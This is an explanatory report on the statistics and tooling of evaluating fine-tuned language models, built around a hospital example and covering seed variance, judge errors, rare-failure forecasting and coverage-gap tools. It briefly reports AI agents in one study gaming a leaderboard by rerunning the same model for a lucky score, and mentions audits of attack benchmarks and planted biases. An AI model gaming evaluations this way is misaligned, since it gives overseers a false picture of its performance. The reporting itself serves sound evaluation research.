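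Seeds can affect the size of a change without changing its direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned small models on ordinary data with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, but fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every run.

How much variation between seeds matters depends on what the hospital wants to claim. If it will use the model it tested, the variation doesn't weaken the result for that model. If it wants to claim that its training method works, or plans to retrain next year on new data, a single run is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they removed parts of their system to see which ones helped. The best flattery score ranged from 17.1% to 29.4% of headroom closed, but each version ran only once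 in this comparison, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than that range. They therefore call the ranking suggestive.

Scores also vary because a model that samples its answers can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each. On one set of 30 competition problems, where one more correct answer raises the score by over three points, the standard deviation between repeats reached 15 points. Averaging several answers per question reduces the variance. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

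### The luckiest of many attempts

Suppose 150 training methods all produce models with a true pass rate of 70%, and the hospital tests each model on 200 items. The scores will scatter around 70%, and the highest of 150 independent scores will on average be about 2.6 standard errors, or 8.5 percentage points, above that. The hospital would report a winner at 78% or 79%, even though all the methods are equally good.

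If all the models answer the same questions, they share some of the same luck and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the winner's false lead is about 6 points. In practice some methods really are better, so the lead is partly earned. The share of a lead that should survive a fresh test is roughly

true variance between methods / (true variance + error variance)

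If the methods' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement error is 3.2 points, a little under half of the winner's measured lead will be real.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' best score is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. Luck in that selection may also partly explain why the winning method against deception did no better in the audit than a method near the middle of the leaderboard. They don't list this among their explanations, and we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed.

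The agents understood the principle and exploited it. Most of their confirmed cheating was rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent reasoned, "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." If the errors in each run are independent, the best of ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, even though the model hasn't changed.

The remedy is to test the winner again on items that played no part in choosing it. The new score can still be wrong by chance, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The held-out results in the August study have this advantage, because Chen and colleagues report them for whichever method led the scored leaderboard. All ten results were better than the untrained model's, which picking the best of 150 can't explain.

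### When the judge makes mistakes

An LLM judge adds errors that do not shrink as the test grows. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 30% of bad answers. If half of a model's answers are good, the judge passes 45% of all answers correctly and 15% by mistake, so the observed pass rate is 60%.

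Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the true rate. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, its mistakes make a real gain look smaller but can't reverse it. With this judge, a true rise from 50% to 80% appears as a rise from 60% to 78%.

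Fine-tuning can also change how the judge responds. Suppose training teaches the hospital's model to write confident, well-organised answers that are no more accurate than before. The judge now passes 95% of the good answers and half of the bad ones.

| | True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| After training that improves accuracy | 80% | 78% | 80% |
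| After training that improves only style | 50% | 72.5% | 71% |

The change of style alone produces an apparent gain of 12.5 points. The correction raises this false gain to 21 points because it divides by 0.6, which enlarges any error in the assumed rates.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of questions changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail otherwise. It compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma was 4.8 points better. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the 95% interval ruled out a tie. The judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than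 Qwen's. The main problem was that, overall, it passed too many of Qwen's answers and too few of Gemma's.

Fiedler compared two different models, so his result does not show how often fine-tuning shifts a judge's error rates. The hospital can check whether this happened to its judge by having doctors grade a sample of answers from before and after training, without telling them which is which. But this takes a lot of grading. With the judge in the example, 100 good and 100 bad answers graded by doctors leave the corrected pass rate uncertain by about ±9 points, however many answers the judge grades. The doctors' 200 grades alone would give ±7 points, so the hospital would do better to ignore this judge. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the same 200 grades would reduce the margin to about ±3.4 points.

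Automatic scorers have a similar weakness. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) tests small models fine-tuned to answer legal exam questions from Bangladesh. For the model with 2 billion weights, the share of outputs on the Bangla exams from which the scoring program could extract no answer fell from 26.1% to 0.2%. If the program marks such outputs wrong, the score rises when the model learns the answer format, even if it learns no law. That is still an improvement for someone who needs usable answers, but it doesn't show that the model knows more law.

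### Failures too rare to appear in the test

If a model fails none of 300 tests, its true failure rate may still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the hospital's doctors ask 100,000 questions a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

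Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test question will draw out a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular output, or sample hundreds of answers and count the bad ones. This gives more information than recording only whether an answer was bad, because a question that looks safe after one answer may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

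They then extrapolate from the most dangerous questions. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. They find that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions. In the invented example below, the factor is one half.

| Number of questions (*n*) | −log *Q*(*n*) | Elicitation probability of the worst question in *n* |
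|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer who asked each of 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failure on the worst of them. But from the measured probabilities of failure, the developer could still predict that a set of 100,000 questions would probably include one that the model gets dangerously wrong about one time in seven.

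Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst ones.

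A factor of ten is a wide margin when the choice is between a risk of 1% and one of 10%, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit, not a forecast. The method's main weakness is its assumption that the questions in use come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Their largest extrapolations covered about a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while a widely used model may answer billions. The forecast also relies on only ten values, so it is sensitive to which questions happen to be in the test.

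Elicitation probabilities can reveal a change from fine-tuning even when the original and fine-tuned models both pass every test. If the highest probabilities rise after training, the model has become riskier even though it has not yet failed. Jones and colleagues did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so this use remains untested.

### Groups too small to judge

A model's average score can rise while its answers about an important group of patients get worse. Suppose nine of the hospital's 200 questions concern children. Fine-tuning raises the overall score from 70% to 80%, but the number of correct answers about children falls from seven to four. Those three extra errors lower the overall score by only 1.5 points, which gains on the other questions more than offset.

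Nine questions are too few to show whether the decline is real. Even if three answers about children turned wrong and none turned right, the p-value would be 0.25. For the loss to be significant, at least six of the nine answers would have to turn wrong and none turn right. A perfect score would be hardly more informative, since the 95% interval for the model's true success rate with children would still reach down to 66%.

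Splitting a larger test into many groups also makes real declines in a single group harder to detect, because the significance threshold must be stricter. The Bangladeshi legal study compares its models before and after fine-tuning in 36 groups of 100 questions, divided by model size, language, exam year and how the model received legal texts. With 36 separate tests at the 5% level, about two would appear significant by chance even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. To prevent such false alarms, the study uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 36 p-values to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. To reach that in a group of 100, at least 11 answers must change in one direction, even if none change in the other.

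The hospital can avoid much of this by deciding before training which few groups matter most and writing enough questions for each. If fine-tuning changes about 30% of the answers about children, the hospital would need roughly 80 questions about children to have a 90% chance of detecting a true fall of 20 points. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point fall, it would need about 310, which is more than its entire test contains.

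## Comparing the tests with a description of the domain

The hospital can write more questions about children only after it notices that its tests have too few. The most direct way to find such gaps is to list what the domain contains, match every test question to an entry in the list, and look for entries with no questions. The hardest parts are writing the list and deciding which questions count towards which entry. Language models can now help with both.

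### GoalCover, from a goal to a list of gaps

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues built GoalCover, a tool that compares a set of fine-tuning data with what the developer wants the model to do. The developer starts by stating a goal, such as a medical question-answering system that supports clinical decisions. A language model then generates questions about missing details, such as which specialties the system should cover, how strongly it should warn about drug interactions, and whether it should cite evidence. The developer's answers lead to further questions until the specification covers the intended use. The model then divides the specification into subgoals, which should not overlap and can each be tested separately.

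Next, an LLM judge scores every training example against every subgoal on a six-step scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (a direct demonstration of the skill), and briefly explains each score. For 9,216 examples and ten subgoals, that makes 92,160 scores.

GoalCover then averages the scores for each subgoal. If an average falls below a chosen threshold, another model reads the explanations of the low scores and summarises what the data lack. Finally, GoalCover recommends remedies, such as adding cardiology cases, and can write synthetic training examples to help fill the gap.

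### Removing data to see whether the scores fall

To test the scoring, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues took 1,000 medical questions, 5,000 bills from the US Congress and 5,000 coding tasks, and used keywords to remove everything on a chosen topic. If the scoring works, the score for that topic's subgoal should fall and the other scores should hardly change.

| What they removed | Targeted subgoal | Average score before | After | Relative fall |
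|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that mention money | Preserving monetary amounts | 0.577 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Bills about health | Healthcare terminology | 0.232 | 0.022 | 91% |
| Machine-learning tasks | Machine-learning libraries | 0.090 | 0.076 | 16% |
| Web-development tasks | Web frameworks | 0.141 | 0.128 | 9% |
| Questions about the heart | Cardiology expertise | 0.068 | 0.050 | 26% |
| Questions about drugs | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.039 | 19% |

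The targeted subgoal's score fell furthest in all six experiments, so the scoring responds to the right topic. The study reports average falls of 25.6% for targeted subgoals and 2.1% for the rest, although the six targeted falls in its detailed results average 31.9%.

The medical results are much less impressive in absolute terms. Removing every question that matched the heart keywords lowered the cardiology score only from 0.068 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 64 removed questions must have averaged about 0.33 for cardiology expertise, so the judge gave even heart questions little credit. The researchers blame the dataset's yes, no or maybe answers, which leave little room to show expertise, and they warn against reading much into any single medical result. To a developer with only one dataset, either score would look like a gap. The scores could show that one version of the data had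 less cardiology than another, but not whether either had enough.

An average also measures how concentrated a topic is rather than how much of it there is. When the researchers removed the bills that mention money, the average score for healthcare terminology rose by 21%, although they had added no health bills. The remaining bills, about 1,270 of the original 5,000, happened to be richer in health terms. The total healthcare score fell by more than two-thirds. A developer would do better to count the examples that score at least 0.8 on each subgoal.

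The researchers wrote the subgoals themselves, so these experiments did not test the conversation with the developer. They argue that a poor set of subgoals would not have produced such a clean separation. That is reasonable evidence that their own subgoals were good, but a busy developer answering a model's questions might end up with a worse list.

### Whether better-matched data train a better model

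The removal experiments involved no training. To test the effect on training, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues returned to Qwen-3-14B and financial reports, the task on which fine-tuning with ordinary data had raised the judge's score from 3.21 to 3.77. They filtered the training data using GoalCover's scores and also used GoalCover to generate synthetic examples.

| Training data | Examples | Judge's score (1–5) | Headroom closed |
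|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,216 | 3.77 | 31% |
| Filtered | 4,375 | 4.12 | 51% |
| Synthetic | 2,209 | 4.02 | 45% |
| Synthetic and original | 11,425 | 3.92 | 40% |
| Synthetic and filtered | 6,584 | 4.20 | 55% |

Filtering removed more than half the data and still gave a better model, which shows that the scores pick out useful examples. But filtering can't fill gaps, so this result doesn't show that the scores find what is missing. The synthetic examples are meant to fill gaps, and adding them to the filtered data raised the score by 0.08.

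The researchers also sorted the test reports into ten subgoals, and the results make that 0.08 hard to explain. When they added synthetic examples to the filtered data, the score rose slightly on one subgoal, stayed the same on three and fell on six. Central-bank communications gained most from filtering, rising from 3.73 to 4.27, and the researchers infer that specialised material benefits most. But that subgoal has only nine test reports, too few to support the inference.

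GPT-5 again supplied both the reward and the test score, and the experiment used only one model and one training algorithm. The result is encouraging for filtering but provides only weak evidence about gaps.

### Trained, tested, both or neither

GoalCover inspects only training data. To find what an evaluation set leaves out, a developer can score the test questions against the same subgoals and compare the counts for the two sets. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues sorted their test reports by subgoal but did not compare those counts with the training data. For the hospital's 1,000-question test, part of the comparison might look like this, using invented numbers and counting only items that score at least 0.8 on a subgoal:

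| Subgoal | Training examples | Test questions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high blood pressure | 240 | 10 | Trained and tested |
| Match drug doses to kidney function | 150 | 25 | Trained and tested |
| Recognise a heart attack behind chest pain | 180 | 0 | Trained but untested |
| Assess a child's fever | 0 | 40 | Tested but untrained |
| Adjust treatment for heart failure | 0 | 0 | Neither |

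Chest pain should worry the hospital most, because if the 180 training examples share a mistake, the model may have learned it, and no test would show this. The hospital should write questions about chest pain and test both the original and the fine-tuned model on them.

The questions on children's fever work as a held-out test because the training data contains no fever cases. A higher score on them suggests that the improvement extends beyond the training topics, and a lower score suggests damage. If the hospital later adds fever cases to the training data, the questions will no longer provide this evidence, and it will need to test another untrained subgoal.

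The hospital should write tests for heart failure before it collects any training data. A subgoal without training examples is worth testing, but the model isn't necessarily weak at it. The model may already handle these cases well, or may have improved through training on other topics, as Llama 3.1 did in cardiology after Yan and colleagues trained it on neurology.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) provides the closest published measure, which is the share of feature combinations in the test data that never occur in the training data. A value of 0 means that the training data included all of them, and 1 means that it included none. For the subgoals in the table, the measure is one-third, because the model had no training on one of the three tested subgoals. To find untested training, the developer has to swap the two datasets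 and calculate the share of trained subgoals that no test question represents, which is also one-third here.

The result depends on how finely the hospital divides the domain. If it used a single subgoal called "cardiology", it would count 420 training examples and ten test questions and see no gap.

### Auditing benchmarks with a grid

Researchers have used the same approach to audit whole collections of benchmarks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) drew a grid of attacks on language models, with four rows for the attacker's aim and six columns for the kind of defence the attack gets around. They described the domain mostly from the literature. A language model extracted attacks from 932 papers, and the researchers arranged these into 507 types, including some they added themselves. They placed six public benchmarks on the grid by hand.

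At least 18 of the 24 cells had no standard test, including one entire row and one entire column. Three of the six benchmarks covered no cells that the other three missed. However, the size of this gap depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Share with a test |
|---|---|
| All cells | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| All cells, ignoring those with only partial coverage | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Cells that contain at least one listed type of attack | 5 of 19 (26%) |
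| Types of attack | About 80% |

The last figure is much higher because the tested cells are the ones that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues reject it because a neglected type of attack may be just as dangerous as a well-studied one. Their objection is fair, but giving every cell the same weight is also arbitrary. The empty row is the most reliable finding, because it would stay empty however the columns were merged or split.

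Sorting items into a grid is also less exact than it looks. When two people independently classified 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86% of the time. Two language models assigned the same cell to 80.5% of 200 attacks and the same row to 94.5%. If a cell is empty and the next one is full, someone should check the items near the boundary before commissioning new tests.

Sorting the tests can also reveal gaps in the description. Two of the benchmarks test a cell that has no entry in the list of 507 types. The hospital should therefore keep any test question that fits none of its subgoals, because the question may belong to a subgoal that everyone forgot to list.

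Other audits have compared tests with an official description of the domain. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses a US government catalogue of work activities to compare 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with 1,016 occupations. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the list of capabilities and tendencies in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They first checked the model's judgements against a sample that experts had labelled. No question tested for evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This result covers only six public benchmarks in 2025, most of them general quizzes, and not the tests that developers run privately.

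A developer can't trim an official list to suit the tests already in hand. But a judge who matches questions to the list too generously can still make the tests seem to cover more of it than they do. In the same audit, an average of 61.6% of the relevant questions in each benchmark counted as tests of the tendency to hallucinate. Only one of the six benchmarks, with 790 questions, was designed to draw out false statements, so most of the matches were presumably ordinary questions that a model might get wrong.

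### Searching for one use at a time

A developer who has no list can start from a single use and search for relevant tests with BenchBrowser, the tool by Diddee and colleagues that found far more tests for Python than for Go. The developer types in a use, such as "recognising a heart attack in a patient with chest pain", and a language model writes three short example questions for it in common benchmark formats. The tool then finds the benchmark items closest in meaning to these examples, and an LLM judge discards the obviously irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds, so the developer can try several wordings.

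To check the results, ten language-technology practitioners made 4,260 judgements on items retrieved for 71 uses, with three people judging each item. An item scored 1 if it was relevant, 0.5 if partly relevant and 0 if irrelevant. For broad topics such as law, the practitioners' average was 0.96 and the LLM judge's was 0.92. For uses that already had a benchmark, the practitioners' average was 0.58 and the judge's was 0.88, so the judge's scores were much too high. The broad topics were the ten that the judge had scored highest, so 0.96 is not a typical score.

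The search also misses many relevant items. When Diddee and colleagues tested it on topics where they knew which items belonged, the first 20 results included about 42% of those items on average. They consider this an underestimate, because an item from high-school chemistry counted as a miss in a search for college chemistry even when it was relevant. Still, a search for chest pain that returns nothing doesn't prove there is a gap, though it is a reason to look further.

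Test items can cover the right subject and still measure the wrong skill. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on purpose-built benchmarks and again on the items that their tool retrieved for the same use. For questions about Hinduism, some of the best models on a multiple-choice test came close to last on items that asked them to complete a passage, which is a different skill. In the hospital's table, ten multiple-choice questions about chest pain would fill the empty entry without showing whether the model can pick out a heart attack from a doctor's hurried notes.

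### Combinations

Tests can cover every entry in a list and still miss combinations of entries. For example, the hospital's dosing questions may include every age group and every level of kidney function. But if, as before, the patients with poor kidney function are exactly those over 75, the test can't expose a model that doses by age instead of kidney function.

Testing every combination soon requires many cases. Three factors with four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Software testers often run only enough cases to cover every pair of values. There are three pairs of factors, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so there are 48 pairs of values to cover. Each case covers three of them, so 16 well-chosen cases can cover all 48. In the table below, the factors are age, kidney function and the form in which the question arrives, and each of the 16 inner cells is one test.

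| Age | Healthy kidneys | Mildly reduced | Moderately reduced | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Exam question | Case notes | Conversation | Referral letter |
| 18–44 | Case notes | Exam question | Referral letter | Conversation |
| 45–75 | Conversation | Referral letter | Exam question | Case notes |
| Over 75 | Referral letter | Conversation | Case notes | Exam question |

Every age group is paired with every level of kidney function, and each form of question appears once in every row and column. The hospital's existing test covers at most six of the 16 pairs of age and kidney function: healthy kidneys in the three younger groups, and the three levels of poor function in patients over 75. Covering every pair instead of every combination saves more tests as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with four values each give more than a million combinations but only 720 pairs,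 and a few dozen tests can cover all the pairs.

Testers call such a set a covering array. They can also measure how many pairs an existing set covers. SoS-VO's *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* does this for two real systems. A set of 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft covered about 94% of the pairs, while a set for an internet encryption protocol covered less than half. A developer could do the same with an evaluation set after labelling each question with its values.

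The case for stopping at pairs comes from past software failures. According to Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing*, studies by the US standards institute from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two inputs caused most failures. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that needed both an altitude setting of zero and a flow of less than 2.2 litres per minute. But LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* describes a fault in a medical device that required four conditions at once, including a charged battery and exactly 31 elapsed days. Tests designed to cover pairs would probably miss it.

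Language models may not follow the same pattern as conventional software. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Wan and Wang altered each picture in 20 ways, such as by blurring it, and each question in 20 ways, such as by adding typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each alteration alone, between 26% and 29% failed under at least one combination, even though fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. When they reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance explains few of the failures.

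The full results let Wan and Wang check how many of the vulnerable questions a smaller set of tests would have found. The ranges cover four models, each with 25 combined tests per question.

| How they chose the 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 40–46% |
| To cover all pairs | 51–57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 61–68% |
| Where other models had failed most often | 66–80% |

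Covering all pairs did better than random choice but missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions. In this experiment, a pair could be a type of picture damage and its strength, or a type of damage and a type of typing error. Many failures depended on all four factors, the two types and the two strengths, and covering pairs does not guarantee that those four values appear together in any test. The models were small, and blurred pictures are very different from medical advice, but the hospital should still treat pairs as a minimum. It can use its remaining tests for combinations where earlier models failed, or where a crude rule such as dosing by age would give the wrong answer.

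### What the description leaves out

The 16 test cases cover every pair of age, kidney function and question form, but none includes a pregnant patient because pregnancy is not one of the factors. GoalCover, the grid and the covering array can all show which entries in the description lack tests, but not which situations the description leaves out. With BenchBrowser, someone has to think of a use before searching for it. A table with tests for every entry can therefore make a developer more confident than the evidence justifies.

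A description of the domain can be checked against a source that wasn't used to write it. Iyer and colleagues compared theirs with an independent survey. The survey cited 26 attack papers within their scope, and only eight of these were among the 932 papers they had collected. Every technique in the other 18 was already on their list, through papers that cited them. This is good evidence that the list was more complete than the collection of papers behind it, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody had yet published.

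The hospital could ask its doctors and nurses to write separate lists of subgoals. Suppose the doctors write 40 and the nurses 30, with 24 on both lists. The doctors' list then includes 80% of the nurses' entries. If the two groups' omissions were unrelated, the doctors' list would also cover about 80% of the whole domain, which would then have about 50 subgoals. The two lists together contain 46, so about four would be missing from both. But people who work on the same wards tend to overlook the same things, so the real number is probably higher. A list of concepts taken from the model's internal activity may supply some of the missing entries.

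## Finding gaps from the model's internal features and score patterns

A language model can represent far more topics and situations than a hospital's staff would think to list. If developers can read some of these from the model's internal activity, they get a list that does not depend on what people remember to include. Patterns in the test scores can give further clues about what the tests miss.

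### A dictionary of concepts

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A single number rarely stands for one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. This restriction tends to make each feature respond to something specific, such as code that checks for palindromes. Another language model then writes a short label for each feature, based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

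Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, treat each feature as a concept that a benchmark may or may not cover. Their dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, has about 65,500 concepts. The method, Competency Gaps, runs every test item through the model and records how active each concept is, averaged over the item's tokens so that long questions don't count for more. The coverage of a concept is then

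coverage = total activation of the concept / average total activation of all concepts

The method also gives each concept a performance score, which is the model's average score on the items, weighted by how active the concept is in each. The table shows a worked example for an invented test with three questions and three concepts.

| | High blood pressure | Kidney function | Pregnancy | Model's answer |
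|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Question 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Question 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Wrong |
| Total activation | 6 | 3 | 0 | |
| Coverage | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Weighted performance | 100% | 33% | Undefined | |

The totals average 3, so blood pressure has a coverage of 2, kidney function 1 and pregnancy 0. A coverage of 1 means the concept is about as prominent as the average concept in this test, not that the test has enough of it. If the hospital added blood pressure questions until that total reached 24, the average would rise to 9 and the coverage of kidney function would fall to a third, even though the kidney questions had not changed. Only a coverage of 0 means the same thing in every test. The performance score is undefined for concepts with zero coverage, so the method can identify an untested area but can't measure how well the model does there.

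### What ten benchmarks leave out

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They found that 314 concepts, less than 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten. One was the assistant explaining why it needs more information. That gap would matter to a hospital whose model should ask for a missing kidney result before recommending a dose. The least covered concepts included keeping professional boundaries in role-play and talking about the assistant's own instructions. One of the best covered was discussion of English football, especially the Manchester teams.

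For these benchmarks, the method appears to extract concepts from the questions alone. Concepts such as setting boundaries or asking for details may therefore look rarer than they are, because they occur in an assistant's answers. But Bohacek and colleagues also analysed data that included answers, from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered concepts.

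The most convincing results are the ones someone checked against the test questions. In MMLU, the test of college-level knowledge, the concepts "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" almost never appeared together. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, had very low coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of its twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool.

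### How much an absent concept proves

Most of the concepts absent from a benchmark don't matter. Nine of the ten benchmarks each miss at least 30% of the concepts in the dictionary, but an arithmetic test doesn't need to cover football. When an LLM judge rated the Llama concepts for relevance to 12 benchmarks, between 5% and 35% were relevant, depending on the benchmark. Someone therefore has to pick out the absent concepts that matter, using a description of what the test is for. This still takes human judgment, but choosing concepts from a list is easier than writing the list from memory.

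A question may also activate a concept without testing it. For example, a question about a broken wrist may mention that the patient is pregnant, which activates the pregnancy concept even if the pregnancy doesn't affect the right answer. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that a low performance score may only mean that a concept tends to appear in harder questions.

The method can't find a concept that the model or the autoencoder doesn't represent, and the dictionary's labels can mislead. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the concepts missing from all ten benchmarks included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although two of the ten are mathematics benchmarks. The feature probably responds to something much narrower than its label suggests. Replacing Llama's dictionary with Gemma's produced similar themes but not the same concepts. Before writing new tests, the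 hospital should read some of the passages that activate a missing concept.

Bohacek and colleagues tried to validate the method against weaknesses that two other tools had found in Llama. This checks the performance scores, not coverage. Competency Gaps recovered all three weaknesses from garak, a security-testing kit, and 42 of the 43 from AutoDetect, a system of AI agents that look for failures. But it also flagged 73 other AutoDetect categories. In total it flagged all but one of the 116 categories, and the one it missed was a weakness AutoDetect had found, so a method that flagged everything would have done slightly better.

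A follow-up experiment is closer to what a developer would need. Qwen3-4B scored low on the concept "foreign languages, names", so the researchers gave it a logic puzzle ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It was right eight times without the names and three times with them. If the names made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. The researchers used only one puzzle. They also didn't try common English names, so names of any kind might have had the same effect.

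### Growing a tree from the test items

A developer can also build a list from the test items. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each item requires. An embedding model converts the descriptions into vectors, so that similar skills lie close together. A clustering program then splits the items into smaller and smaller groups until each group holds a single item. The language model names every group, working from the smallest groups to the largest.

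The tree separates strong and weak areas that the overall score combines. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry. EvalTree flags a branch if the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the developer chooses, both on the whole branch and on every sub-branch with enough items. The sub-branch condition prevents it from flagging all of algebra when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for testing many branches at once, so some flags will be due to chance.

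In a test on simulated results with ten planted weaknesses, EvalTree identified the weaknesses more accurately than two earlier methods for most lengths of the weakness list. Training data generated for the weak branches raised a model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as the same amount of general mathematics data. A weak branch can also be a sign of a bad scoring rule. In one branch of Chatbot Arena, small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked above GPT-4 because many of the requests were toxic and voters preferred models that complied.

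To check a fine-tuned model, the hospital could build the tree once and compare the original and fine-tuned models on every branch. This may reveal losses that don't show up in the average score, but the tree has no branch for a skill that no item tests, so ten questions about high blood pressure won't produce a branch for chest pain.

Questions from another source could help here. Zeng and colleagues place new items in an existing tree by following the nearest cluster at each fork, so a question about chest pain would go into the closest branch even if it did not belong there. If the hospital also recorded how far each new question was from its branch, a group of distant questions would suggest a missing branch.

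### Comparing the model before and after training

Fine-tuning can leave traces of what the model learned, and these can suggest tests that the developer did not think of. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 artificial models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They fed the first few words of 10,000 random web texts to each model and to its original version. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts.

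They interpret this average difference in two ways. The first finds the words most closely linked to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. The second adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers an ordinary prompt. This made the financial-advice model answer a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

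An AI agent then tried to work out what each model's training had been about. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models when it had these traces and could send the models up to five prompts. Without the traces, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The hospital knows what it trained its model on, but not which rule the model learned. Suppose that after training on drug doses, the traces on unrelated text are full of words about old age. The hospital should then suspect that the model goes by age instead of kidney function, and test it on younger patients with kidney failure. The trace is only a hint, so the hospital needs such a test or a behavioural audit to confirm the fault.

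These traces may be much weaker in real products. Minder and colleagues think they are a form of overfitting, in which the model reduces its training error by always representing the theme that every training example shares. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, the agents' average grade never rose above the grade for naming the core topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace, while more realistic training for a particular domain left a partial one. Careful developers mix in ordinary data to protect the model's general abilities, which also removes much of this evidence.

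A later paper, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each position in a reference text, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear in these lists most often. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts of unrelated text to one part of fine-tuning data. On models with deliberately planted biases, it found words related to about a third of those biases. The results depend on the reference text, which can have coverage gaps too. For example, multilingual text revealed behaviours that depended on the language of the question.

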